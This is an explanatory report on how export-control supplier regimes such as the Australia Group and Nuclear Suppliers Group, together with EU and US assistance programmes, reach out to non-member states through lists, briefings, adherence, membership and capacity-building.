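# Outreach and assistance by supplier regimes to non-member states

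## What supplier regimes are and why they approach outsiders

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common export rules and apply them through their national laws. The rules cover goods, software and know-how that could help someone make nuclear, chemical, biological or conventional weapons, or the missiles that carry them. Many of the items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. For example, a corrosion-resistant pump works equally well in a pesticide factory and a nerve-agent plant.

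Most countries sit in none of these groups. They nevertheless buy the listed goods, pass them through their ports and in some cases manufacture them. The regimes and their members therefore spend time and money on non-member states, meaning states that take no part in a given regime's decisions, whether or not they follow its rules. They send officials to explain the rules, invite governments to adopt them, and pay for laws, licensing offices and customs training. Exporters of advanced AI would face the same task if they formed an AI supplier regime, a hypothetical group of states that would coordinate exports of AI chips, computing services or models. (Compute, in that trade, is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models.)

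*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) counts four multilateral regimes. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material, equipment and technology, and dual-use goods that could serve a nuclear weapons programme. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987, tries to limit the spread of ballistic missiles and other unmanned delivery systems. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods and technologies.

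### How the two oldest regimes began

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed in response to India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974. India had used Canadian and American technology, and its Canadian research reactor came without safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) traces the idea of a suppliers' meeting to a conversation that July between Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff. An older body, the Zangger Committee, already interpreted the export clause of the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but its tie to the treaty put off exporters such as France, which had not joined the NPT.

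Seven governments met in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They tried to keep their work secret, but press leaks and some members' worry about looking like a cartel made secrecy harder to defend. The IAEA published their guidelines in February 1978. The archives Stewart used show that in November 1975 the founders discussed bringing in developing "customer" countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision. They also considered Australia but left it out, because inviting one uranium producer would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon.

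The Australia Group grew out of the Iran-Iraq war. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several governments responded with export controls on such chemicals. According to the Australia Group's *History*, these controls differed between countries, and buyers were soon trying to get round them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the controls, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The group extended its work to biological weapons in the early 1990s. By June 2026 its participants were 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group 2026). The NSG has 48 participating governments.

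### From a control list to a licence

A regime's main product is its control list, which sets out the items whose export needs a government licence. The Australia Group keeps five such lists: ingredients for chemical weapons, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. An entry usually describes an item by technical thresholds, so that controls apply to special pumps, for example, but not ordinary ones.

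Technical experts from the member governments draft each control-list entry, the members agree to it by consensus, and the regime publishes it. Each government then writes the entry into its national rules, and exporters have to apply for a licence only after that. In 2025, for example, the NSG changed its entry on turboexpanders, which chill a gas by letting it expand. It lowered the outlet temperatures that bring a machine under control and added helium to the gases covered. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) explained at that year's NPT review conference that each government chooses whether to act on the annual notice of such changes or wait for the IAEA's official publication, which comes every three years.

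National officials then decide each application themselves, without a vote by the regime. Items that require a licence can still be exported, and the Australia Group's *Background Paper* describes refusal as the exception, for cases that raise a particular concern about diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to a user or use that the exporting state did not authorise. Under the regimes' "no undercut" rule, a member consults a fellow member before approving a sale that the other has refused. Under the "catch-all" rule, a government can stop even an unlisted item if it suspects that the buyer wants it for a weapons programme.

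The regimes' rules are not international law. A Zangger Committee history reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026) states that the committee's understandings "have no status in international law". The Australia Group's participants take on no legally binding obligations, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that the NSG has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance. Governments wanted it this way because they regard licensing as a sovereign decision. France made clear at the outset of the nuclear talks that it would not accept institutions to formalise whatever the suppliers agreed.

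That choice is why the regimes decide by consensus. A government that lost a vote could decline to change its own law, and no court or inspector could make it. A common list is also much less useful if one large supplier stays outside it and makes the sales that the others refuse. So the members act only when all of them agree, which can delay controls for years. In the 1970s most of the London group wanted to sell nuclear equipment only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities ("full-scope" safeguards). France refused, and the group held no meetings between 1978 and 1991. Stewart found that British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use goods but, without a forum in which to raise it, needed several years to arrange ad hoc controls. Members adopted the full-scope condition and a dual-use list in 1992, after the discovery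 of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. More recently, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine has hampered work in every regime except the Australia Group, the only one Russia does not participate in.

### One shipment through a non-member's port

Export controls can fail when only member states apply them, as in this invented case. A company in a member state sells six corrosion-resistant pumps, all on the control list, to a trading firm in a non-member state with a busy port. The firm says a local pesticide factory will use them. The member state's licensing office finds nothing against the buyer and approves the sale. The pumps spend nine days in a warehouse at the port, then leave with new papers that describe them as water-treatment parts. They go to a front company in a third country, which hands them to a chemical weapons programme. Moving goods through an intermediate country on the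 way to their destination is called transshipment, and the handover to the weapons programme is called diversion.

Non-members had several chances to stop the pumps:

1. Before the sale, an official in the port state could have checked whether the pesticide factory existed and had ordered any pumps. Without such an office to ask, the member state had little beyond the buyer's own paperwork.
2. On arrival, customs officers could have opened the crates. They would have needed a law that let them inspect goods in transit, and enough training to tell a listed pump from an ordinary one.
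3. Before departure, a re-export law would have obliged the trading firm to apply for a second licence and name the new customer.
4. A broker arranged the second sale, a bank moved the money and a shipping line took the cargo. Controls on those services would have given the port state another way in, even if nobody looked inside a crate.
5. At the final border, customs officers in the third country could have seized the pumps from the front company. This works against smugglers and terrorists. It does nothing if the government there runs the weapons programme.
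6. Afterwards, prosecutors in the port state could have charged the trading firm. That would not have brought the pumps back, though it might have put off the next firm.

The member state controls none of these points. It can ask the buyer to promise not to resell, but somebody in the port state has to notice when the buyer breaks that promise. If a manufacturer in the port state learns to make the pumps, the next buyer can get them without dealing with a member state.

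Participants in the Australia Group agreed that their controls would work better if other potential exporters and transhipment countries adopted similar ones. Some began bilateral talks with such countries in early 1986, within a year of the group's first meeting. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's chronology, that group approved revised guidance on its contacts with outsiders in 2017, with transit and transhipment countries named as a target.

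### Why outsiders resent the rules

The port state may see the matter differently, since it had no part in writing the list. It would have to pay for the inspectors and bear the delays to its shipping, and its own factories need licences from abroad to buy the same pumps. But not adopting effective export controls could make it harder for the state to buy nuclear items. The NSG's guidelines have made such controls in the buyer's country a criterion for supply since 2005, according to the group's description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

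Outsiders also have a legal argument. The three main treaties against weapons of mass destruction ask states to give up the weapons, or to accept that others keep them, and offer civilian access to the technology in return. Diplomats call that access "peaceful uses". The promises are these:

- Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. Parties also undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for that purpose.
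- Article X of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention contains nearly the same undertaking for biological agents and toxins, and adds cooperation on preventing disease.
- Article XI of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention extends the idea to chemistry. It also requires parties to review their rules on trade in chemicals and make them consistent with the convention's object and purpose.

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, hold that they have already made binding promises not to acquire these weapons and that a self-selected club should not add conditions. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) report in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* that many developing states question the NSG's legitimacy and see it as a cartel that seeks to deny them technology. The movement wants universal rules that all states negotiate, and China,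 although it belongs to the NSG, has taken a similar complaint to the UN General Assembly. Non-members of the Australia Group also complain that refusing a country membership amounts to accusing it of wanting the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*.

Suppliers answer that the treaties also forbid parties to help others get the weapons, and that no party can honour that ban without checking its exports. The United States has argued that Article IV of the NPT gives no unconditional right to a transfer, and that the supplier may judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's aims. The NSG adds that its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. The suppliers' account of their own conduct leaves out sales that buyers never sought because they expected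 a refusal.

The parties to the NPT have taken a middle position. Their 2000 review conference asked that supplier arrangements be transparent and that their guidelines not hamper peaceful nuclear development. This request is hard to reconcile with the claim that such arrangements breach the treaty merely by existing. The objection to who writes the rules and who judges the buyer is stronger, and it would hold however many licences suppliers approved.

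### Resolution 1540

Until 2004, a non-member could fairly describe export controls on the regimes' model as a policy for other states. The weapons treaties prohibited their parties from assisting weapons programmes but left much of the implementation to each government. The UN Security Council changed this on 28 April 2004, when it adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)* by 15 votes to none. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose binding duties on all UN members, including those that never signed the weapons treaties.

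The resolution requires every state to refrain from supporting non-state actors, such as terrorists, who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw their attempts. States must also account for and protect sensitive materials, police their borders, and maintain "appropriate effective" controls on exports. The resolution covers transit, trans-shipment, re-export, brokering, finance, transport, checks on end-users, and penalties for violators, which closely matches the details of the invented shipment. Brockmann calls it the first international legal requirement for states to have adequate export control systems.

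The resolution did not make the regimes' rules binding on all states. The Council only called on states to develop control lists "when necessary", named no regime's list as the standard, and left "appropriate" and "effective" undefined. The port state must therefore control the pumps' onward shipment if they count as weapons-related material, but it may write its own list. The Australia Group and the NSG already have lists, and many non-members have copied them. The resolution also leaves rights under the three treaties unchanged, so the dispute over peaceful uses continued as before.

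The resolution also did not provide the means to carry out the duty. It recognises that some states lack the necessary laws, experience or money, and invites others to help in response to specific requests. The UN later built a system to match these requests with offers of help. A government that had turned away a regime's visitors in 2003 now had a legal reason to listen to them and a basis for requesting their help.

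### Three things a supplier can offer

Diplomats tend to call all such contact "cooperation", although it takes very different forms. Outreach means briefings, visits and invitations meant to inform non-member states and persuade them to adopt a regime's rules. For example, the Australia Group's chair might send an official to explain a new control-list entry for pumps to the port state's trade ministry. Outreach may lead the port state to declare formally that it will follow the group's guidelines and control lists, which makes it an adherent, though it still has no vote.

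Capacity-building is help with laws, licensing, customs and enforcement so that a state can control its own exports. A donor might pay lawyers to draft the port state's re-export law and train its customs officers to recognise listed pumps. Capability transfer gives a state the use of the technology itself, through equipment, services, training or know-how. The port state would get the pesticide factory, including the pumps, and chemists who can run it. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme transfers capability when it helps countries use nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and water management.

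Both training and equipment can count as either capacity-building or capability transfer. Teaching an inspector to spot reactor parts is capacity-building, while teaching an engineer to run the reactor is capability transfer. The distinction matters for the treaty argument because Articles IV, X and XI concern the exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for civilian use. A customs course may be useful to the port state for its own reasons, but it mainly produces a better-guarded port, which the supplier already wanted.

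## How the Australia Group and Nuclear Suppliers Group engage non-members

A non-member can engage with either group in several ways, from downloading a control list to applying to join the members who write it. The table lists these in order of commitment.

| Tool | What the outsider gives | What it receives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published lists and handbooks | Nothing, unless it writes the list into its own law | A ready-made technical standard, with updates | Members write the list, and the outsider chooses whether to use it |
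| Briefing by the chair | Officials' time, and perhaps an account of its own controls | An explanation of the rules and recent changes, and some advice | Either side can propose one, and the chair arranges it |
| Regional dialogue or outreach session | Attendance | Presentations, a chance to ask questions, contact with other governments | The group, which sends the invitations |
| Adherence | A public promise to follow the guidelines and lists | Information and closer contact with the chair, but no vote | The outsider alone |
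| Membership | A working export control system and a commitment to share information | A vote, and access to confidential discussions | All existing members, by consensus |

### Published lists and handbooks

The port state from the earlier example could copy the Australia Group's lists into its own law without telling anyone, which would save it much work. Maletta and colleagues argue that an export control authority with few resources probably could not follow technical developments in the nuclear field and keep its own list up to date. The NSG's members follow these developments and update their list every year, then publish it with a short explanation of each change.

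According to Brockmann, most of the states that introduced export control systems after Resolution 1540 use some version of the Australia Group's lists. Some consult them while drafting a national list. Others adopt the European Union's dual-use list, which merges the lists of all four regimes, and so apply the group's controls without dealing with the group.

The available NSG figures date from 2015, when the group's chair reported that 15 outreach partners had fully harmonised their export controls with its guidelines and lists, and that 79 UN members had adopted nuclear control lists. If the second number includes the group's own 48 participants, only about 30 non-members had such a list. A state may also have a list without its customs officers checking any cargo against it.

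Officials also need to know how to apply a control-list entry. The NSG publishes good-practice documents for this and promoted five of them at the 2026 NPT review conference. One deals with brokering and transit, another with "intangible" transfers, such as know-how sent by email. As of mid-2025, the Australia Group had published no guidance on particular problems of implementation, though the United States maintains an informal handbook that explains the group's list entries. Brockmann reports that non-members regularly say the other regimes' guides help them adopt the rules. The Australia Group does publish the factors its members weigh before they list an item, which gives outsiders some idea of what the group may control next.

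### Briefings by the chair

According to a presentation at a Tokyo seminar in January 2014, the Australia Group engaged around 50 non-members a year. That figure included briefings that Australian diplomats posted abroad gave on control-list changes, so contact with many of the 50 may have been slight. Visits were rarer. Brockmann's selection of the group's outreach lists bilateral meetings with six governments in 2014, three in 2015 and two in 2016. These included meetings with India in 2014, four years before it joined the group, and with Kazakhstan in 2015, the year it adhered. The visits may have helped, but the chair may also have visited governments that were already interested.

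*Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation and the Australia Group*, a set of slides from February 2020, gives an idea of what outreach audiences hear. The slides explain that a member's officials assess an export by asking whether the stated use makes sense, whether the buyer is genuine and what record the buyer's country has on export controls. Near the end, they state that the group "is actively asking countries to adhere".

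A government that wants to hear from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) contacts the chair through Japan's mission in Vienna, which handles the group's administration. According to the NSG's *Outreach* web page, the chair may then arrange a visit or regular briefings on drawing up and updating a national control list. The government can also describe its own system and ask for advice. The chair and the heads of the group's subsidiary bodies run a yearly programme of such visits, mainly to applicants and to nuclear suppliers outside the group.

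Australia has always chaired the Australia Group, and a small secretariat in its foreign ministry maintains contacts with non-members from year to year. The NSG's chair rotates, and since 2022 it has passed from Argentina to Brazil, then to South Africa and back to Argentina. In Brockmann's view, regimes with a rotating chair often manage only initiatives that fit into a one-year term. For example, Mabhongo, the South African chair, promised in *Chair's Corner* to work with non-members "with special consideration for the needs of developing States", but left the post in 2025. Australia's permanent role avoids this problem but leaves one government to do nearly all the work.

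Individual members also brief non-members on their own. *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a Japanese presentation to the Australia Group's 2026 plenary, the annual meeting of all members. The presentation covered Japan's regular talks with senior Asian officials and its outreach in the Philippines.

### Regional dialogues and invitation-only sessions

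Before the pandemic, the Australia Group's main regular outreach was the Australia Group Dialogue, a meeting for one region at a time. The group held dialogues for Latin American states in Buenos Aires in 2017, African states in London in 2018 and Middle Eastern states in Malta in 2019. It invited a wide range of governments, and the chair briefed their officials on the group's work and recent changes to its control lists. Officials could also ask questions.

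Brockmann found no report of a regional dialogue after the Australia Group resumed large in-person meetings in 2022. Instead, the group ran outreach sessions for selected non-members at its meetings between annual plenaries, in Rome in February 2023 and Berlin in January 2024. It held another at the July 2025 plenary in Sydney. According to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2025), Singapore took part, and India and South Korea described how they run their own controls.

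A small session suits a country like Singapore, which has an advanced export control system and can discuss details with other licensing officials. The group is unlikely to invite a government that has no export control office and has not yet shown interest, but a regional meeting with a long guest list can reach that government. A regional meeting is also easier to reconcile with the group's claim to be open.

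The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) organised collective outreach events occasionally until 2014 and resumed them only in July 2025, during its plenary week in Cape Town. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) describes the 2025 event as an interactive seminar for African states that apply the group's guidelines or are considering it.

Meanwhile, outsiders also learned less about the NSG's decisions. Since 2022, its participants have failed several times to agree on the public statement that normally follows a plenary. Reitmann (2023), in *Reforming the 'London Club'*, blames the 2022 failure on relations between Russia and the West. Some chairs have instead posted notes on their own section of the group's website, and the group issued a Chair's Statement on the last day of the Cape Town meeting (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2025). The Australia Group has always published its results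 in the chair's name. In practice every member has agreed to the text, but a dispute over wording could not stop the chair from issuing a statement.

### Adherence

An adherent publicly promises to apply the groups' control lists, which some other non-members copy without a public promise. The promise does not need any member's acceptance, and neither group checks whether the state keeps it.

A government adheres to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines by writing to the head of the IAEA, which publishes the letter. According to the group's *Adherence* web page, such declarations "provide no rights or privileges". The group says only that it is open to telling adherents about changes to the guidelines and lists. Israel adhered in August 2004. India and Pakistan followed within nine days of each other in May 2016, then Namibia in December 2016, Jordan in June 2017 and the United Arab Emirates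 in January 2022. Adherence does not reliably indicate a state's politics, since four of these six states voted for all three of China's UN resolutions against export restrictions.

The Australia Group opened its own route for non-members to adhere in 2014. A state notifies the chair, and in return the group offers "a broader range of information from AG participants", according to its statement that year. Kazakhstan adhered in 2015. Brockmann reports that the group has routinely invited Kazakhstan to its dialogues, briefed it on list changes and offered help with applying the rules. No other state followed for ten years. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere but had sent no formal notification by mid-2025.

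Albania became the Australia Group's second adherent on 20 May 2025, and Montenegro became the third later that year. The group's June 2026 plenary statement calls 2025 a historic year because of these two declarations. But none of the three adherents is the kind of state the group most needs. Members said in their plenary statement (Australia Group, 2024) that they wanted adherents to include "key transport and transhipment hubs". Singapore, which has one of the busiest ports in the world, applies the group's lists and attended its 2025 outreach session, but has not adhered.

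### Membership

Membership is the only tool that gives an outsider a say in the rules. A member of the Australia Group can block a change to the control lists. It also learns which exports other members have refused, and hears their assessments of particular countries and of attempts to buy listed goods illegally. Admission takes six steps:

1. The interested state sends the chair a diplomatic note.
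2. The chair circulates the note, and the members decide whether to consider an application. They do this by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline.
3. The chair asks the state for a formal application, with details of its export control law and policy.
4. The state submits the application.
5. The members compare it with their criteria and can question the applicant, either directly or through the chair.
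6. Once the chair is satisfied that they have finished, the members decide by consensus, and the chair tells the applicant the result.

The first two steps save a state from preparing a full application before the members are ready to consider it. An applicant to the Australia Group must be a party in good standing to both the Biological and the Chemical Weapons Conventions. It must already control everything on the group's lists, enforce those controls with legal penalties, and be able to exchange confidential information. It must also make, export or tranship listed items. A country that only buys listed items, such as pumps, therefore cannot join, even though the group's rules determine whether it can get them.

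These requirements, and the need for every member's consent, have kept growth slow. The group had 30 member states by 1996 and added ten more, mostly European, between 2000 and 2007. Since then it has admitted only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018, even though Resolution 1540 led many more countries to set up export controls. India was still the newest member at the group's fortieth anniversary (Australia Group, 2025).

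The NSG also admits members by consensus but, unlike the Australia Group, expects applicants to have adhered to its guidelines first. Reitmann doubts that it should grow much further, because each new participant makes consensus harder. He adds that most outsiders are small countries that export nothing nuclear and have neither the resources for membership nor an interest in it. Their ports still matter because illicit goods can pass through them. The network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which supplied the weapons programmes of Libya and North Korea, reportedly moved goods through more than 30 shipping points. Reitmann recommends that such countries adhere to the guidelines without joining the group.

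### India's two applications

India has joined the Australia Group but not the NSG. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that India and Pakistan have both formally applied to the NSG, and that it has rejected them each time because neither belongs to the NPT.

The Australia Group could admit India under its ordinary criteria because India had joined both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. The equivalent criterion for the NSG is membership of the NPT, which India cannot join without giving up its nuclear weapons, because the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967. However, the NSG has not always required NPT membership, since France helped found the group while outside the treaty. Its members could make another exception if they all agreed.

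Getting all participants to agree is harder in the NSG than in the Australia Group. China and Russia participate in the NSG but don't belong to the Australia Group, so they had no vote on India's application there. Pakistan's bid to join the NSG complicates agreement further. Pakistan has long complained that NSG participants give India special treatment, and if India entered first, it could veto Pakistan's application.

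India told the NSG's members that it wanted access to nuclear raw materials for its power programme. But the group had already adopted a policy on civilian nuclear trade with India in 2008, so membership would have mattered more for India's influence over later rules than for its access to materials.

The two cases also show that adherence and membership are only loosely connected. India adhered to the NSG's guidelines in 2016 but remains outside the group. It joined the Australia Group without ever becoming a formal adherent, whereas Kazakhstan has been an adherent for eleven years and is still not a member.

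### Why many states copy the lists and few adhere

A state that copies the Australia Group's lists already has most of what the group can offer it. Brockmann names the Philippines and Singapore as examples. Both have advanced controls that include the lists, and he considers them well placed to adhere or even apply for membership. If either adhered by writing to the chair, it would gain closer contact and some additional information. The group has never specified on its website what that information is, so an official would have few benefits to cite when recommending adherence to a minister.

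Sending the letter also limits a government's freedom of action, because it commits itself publicly to follow rules on which it has no vote. A state that only copies the lists can skip an amendment without breaking a promise. Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class membership, or fear that they would appear to have settled for less than full membership. The group cannot assure them that the status is temporary. It has made clear that, whatever conditions an adherent meets, it can become a member only if the existing members agree.

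Some governments see no need for the Australia Group's rules. They believe they meet their international obligations if they have laboratory safety rules and control certain viruses and toxins, as well as the chemicals listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention. This leaves a gap because, according to the 2020 slides, about 25 of the 64 chemical weapons ingredients the group controlled were not on the convention's schedules.

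Brockmann's explanations for why states adhere draw partly on conversations and interviews that he and his colleagues held while helping countries build export controls. He offers them as possibilities, and no survey has measured how much each one matters. The record of adherence provides a rough check. Since 2014, five states have adhered to the NSG and three to the Australia Group. The NSG, unlike the Australia Group, promises adherents nothing, so better information can hardly be what attracted those five.

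India and Pakistan probably adhered because both wanted to join the NSG, which expects applicants to adhere to its guidelines first. Others may have had commercial motives. Namibia mines uranium and the United Arab Emirates runs a nuclear power station, so both have reason to look like reliable partners in nuclear trade. Albania and Montenegro are candidates for membership of the European Union, whose member states all belong to the Australia Group. If that is why they adhered, their example will not persuade a port state in Asia. These are guesses based on few cases, but in each case the likely reward was something other than what the group offers adherents.

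### Brockmann's reform proposals

Brockmann's June 2025 recommendations for the Australia Group deal most directly with the vague benefits of adherence. He wants the group to list on its website what adherents receive, expand those benefits, give adherents all its existing guidance documents, and produce new ones regularly. A published list would help an official who has to explain the benefits in a memo. He also asks the group to consider publishing the same documents for every country. This would be good for export controls generally, but it would remove one of the few advantages adherents could have had over countries that copy the group's controls without formally adhering.

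He also suggests that the group tell outsiders about the economic gains from export controls. Studies of trade data have found that countries with such controls trade more in high-technology and dual-use goods. This may be because suppliers trust them more, but countries that already trade heavily in such goods may also be the most likely to adopt controls. Even if the controls do cause the extra trade, the port state would get the same benefit by copying the lists and enforcing them, without writing to the chair.

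Brockmann proposes that the Australia Group first encourage states to adhere if they make, export or tranship listed items and are already strengthening their controls. Later, it would invite emerging economies with large biotechnology industries and mature controls to begin "a process leading to possible AG membership". He would keep all the membership criteria and the consensus rule. A candidate would then know that the members were interested and what they expected of it. Kazakhstan has not been told this much. The group still could not promise a candidate membership, because admission would require consensus.

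His plan does least about adherents' second-class status, because even with more benefits they would still hear about rule changes only after the members had made them. Proposals for the NSG address this more directly. Maletta and colleagues suggest that the group ask non-members for questions and feedback on particular list entries. Reitmann suggests that it publish the dates of its meetings, so that outsiders can comment on proposals in time. Either measure would give adherents some influence without a vote. Reitmann also recommends a model letter of adherence and exchanges between states that have adhered and states that are considering it, since a doubtful government may trust its peers more than the group. He expects China and Russia to resist such reforms, but points out that a few willing members could carry out several of them without waiting for consensus.

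Brockmann's remaining proposals aim to make the group more visible. It would hold more collective events, report on its visits and the help it has given, and advertise its standing offer to assist with export control laws. It would also work more closely with the EU's training programmes, whose partner countries already have some commitment to export controls. These steps could reach governments that believe the treaties require nothing more of them, provided someone explains what the longer lists are for.

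Brockmann presented options for reform to the Sydney plenary in July 2025. The members agreed there to increase "individual and joint outreach", and they repeated the pledge almost word for word in Paris in June 2026. Neither statement includes a new benefit for adherents or describes a route to membership.

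## How EU and US programmes help states build export controls

A regime's chair can explain a control list in an afternoon, but writing the law behind it and training the people who apply it take years. The regimes have too little money to pay for that work, so individual members provide the practical help, choosing their own partners and using their own budgets.

The European Union and the United States are by far the largest donors of assistance for building export controls. The EU runs the Partner-to-Partner (P2P) Export Control Programme for Dual-Use Goods, and the US State Department runs the Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme.

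### The EU's Partner-to-Partner programme

The EU began in 2004 by hiring the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to run a pilot project in three countries of South East Europe. According to Michel and Lehofer in *Incentives of Europe for Non-Proliferation Outreach Activities*, a collection of essays largely by people who worked on such programmes, the work expanded to 18 countries in 2008–2010 and 28 in 2011–2013, and by about 2017 the EU's global programme worked in 34. By 2024 the European Commission counted long-term partnerships with more than 50 countries.

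The current global project has a budget of €6 million and runs from December 2023 through December 2026. The European Union's web page for the project lists 51 partners, including Albania, India, Singapore and Zambia. The budget averages less than €120,000 per partner over three years, which is enough for expert visits and workshops but not for the salaries of a new licensing office.

The Commission funds P2P, but other organisations deliver it. *Elaborating a Strategic Trade System of Dual-Use Items* (Michel, Paile-Calvo and Vella, 2024) lists the current implementers as Expertise France (a French public agency), the French and German export licensing offices, the universities of Liège and Barcelona, and King's College London. Many of the trainers are serving licensing or customs officials, so a partner can learn from someone who handles the same kind of application at home. But each trip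 takes that official away from the office for days. In Croatia, which began as a recipient and now supplies experts, managers weigh each request against their own staff shortage.

P2P has also helped spread the EU's dual-use control list. The Commission officials who manage the programme call the list the de facto international standard and write that many non-EU countries have based their laws on the European model, but they do not say how many.

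### The US programme

American help with export controls began after the collapse of the Soviet Union, when the Defense Department worked with post-Soviet states and their neighbours to keep sensitive materials from leaking out. The State Department set up EXBS in 1998 and extended the work to about 64 countries on five continents. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Export Control and Related Border Security*, the programme also trains border police to intercept illegal shipments and makes sure ports have equipment to screen suspicious cargo.

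EXBS, the American programme, has far more money than the EU's P2P. Andrea Viski, who compares the two in Michel and Lehofer's volume, puts the EXBS budget for 2016 at $58.7 million. The EU was then spending about €7 million on its projects over two or three years, so EXBS had roughly twenty times as much per year. A substantial part of the EXBS budget went on equipment, which the EU seldom supplies. It also paid for around twenty resident advisers, who worked from US embassies and covered some forty countries. A resident adviser can telephone a customs chief every week, whereas a visiting expert may see him twice a year. The EU tried resident experts in Jordan and Kazakhstan but never made them a regular part of P2P.

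EXBS assistance is meant to end when a country "graduates", meaning that it has completed the programme and can run export controls of an international standard by itself. Five countries had graduated by 2005, which met the programme's target. In practice the distinction between graduates and current recipients is less clear, because Croatia attended meetings for graduates while it was still eligible for active funding.

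The White House Office of Management and Budget gave EXBS its highest rating, "Effective". Its *Export Control Assistance* attributes the rating to multi-year plans for each country, 25 overseas offices that oversaw the work and checked how recipients used American equipment, and the five graduations. The rating therefore measured good management and progress in building institutions, but not whether fewer controlled goods reached weapons programmes, which is harder to assess.

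### EXBS in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the State Department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation, which now issues EXBS grants. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the merger had ended friction between two offices that were often at odds. DiNanno also said the bureau used export controls to protect American industry as well as national security, and wanted foreign partners to do more themselves.

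The programme kept most of its money but received it in stages. The budget office has to release funds that Congress has approved before a department can commit them. OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, which reproduces these decisions for money available in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, shows EXBS rising from $18.6 million to $41.0 million, and then to $55.0 million in a later decision. The final figure is close to the 2016 budget in cash terms, but a decade of inflation has reduced what it buys. Before the first increase, the programme could commit only about a third of what it eventually received, which makes it hard to promise a partner several years of support. The figures show what the department was allowed to commit, not what it spent.

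For fiscal year 2026, Congress agreed $870 million for the wider account that funds EXBS. The explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee sets aside money from that account for the International Atomic Energy Agency and landmine clearance, and $13 million for an initiative on AI safety and security. It sets no separate sum for EXBS, so the programme's share depends largely on the State Department. In May 2026 a Texas congressman introduced the *Strategic Export Controls and Border Security Enhancement Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. If it became law, the bill would give the work a firmer legal basis by authorising an Office of Export Controls and Border Security within the new bureau.

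A grant notice from June 2026 gives some idea of current priorities. The State Department's *Data Analytics & AI to Counter Global Diversion* (2026) offers $5.9 million to a single organisation, about as much as the EU's global project spends in three years. The winner will train export control authorities to analyse trade data, build a smartphone app that helps border officers recognise controlled goods, and teach governments to approach companies when the data show a suspicious pattern. EXBS has long covered licensing, customs and contact with industry, so it is mainly the tools that are new. They will be most useful to countries that already have an export control authority, while a port state without an export control law would still need the older kind of help.

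### Duplicate offers and the redesign of P2P

By the mid-2010s, some partner countries were tired of receiving assistance. Michel and Lehofer report that the EU and the United States competed for partners and often offered similar or identical activities. Invitations tended to go to the same institutions, so a few officials received repeated training, sometimes from rival programmes, while other agencies received little. Some countries had attended seminars since the first phase and were still considering whether to have an export control system.

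The donors also taught somewhat different things. EXBS organised its work around laws, licensing, enforcement, outreach to industry and coordination between agencies. The German licensing office, which ran the EU's projects for years, used a similar set of five but included sanctions instead of coordination. Viski asks whether a country in both programmes would get a clear idea of what a complete system looks like. Resolution 1540 does not settle this, because it requires only "appropriate" and "effective" controls.

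The EU responded with a new approach in which a partner government and EU experts work through four questions: why the country wants controls, what goods and activities they should cover, who should run them, and how officials should decide on licences. The order matters because a customs course is of little use to a government that has not decided it wants controls. The partner also helps choose the assistance, which it had less chance to do when a donor arrived with a standard set of seminars.

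In the same volume, A.H. van der Meer and Lehofer called for seminars to become the exception, and for more case studies, longer postings for experts and a larger role for officials from advanced partner countries. They also suggested that the EU consider tying some development aid to progress on export controls, though this fits poorly with the idea of partnership.

Redesigning one programme could not stop another donor from offering the same course. Croatia, as a recipient, had dealt with this by arranging its own seminars jointly with both programmes, but that takes a confident and well-organised government. In Southeast Asia, the donors later coordinated the work themselves. A P2P project that ran there from 2021 to 2024 set up six-monthly meetings of ten donors and international bodies, including the United States, Japan, Australia and the World Customs Organization. The European Union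 reports that it then worked with EXBS on Vietnam's first law on dual-use trade and on resuming activities in Indonesia after a break of several years.

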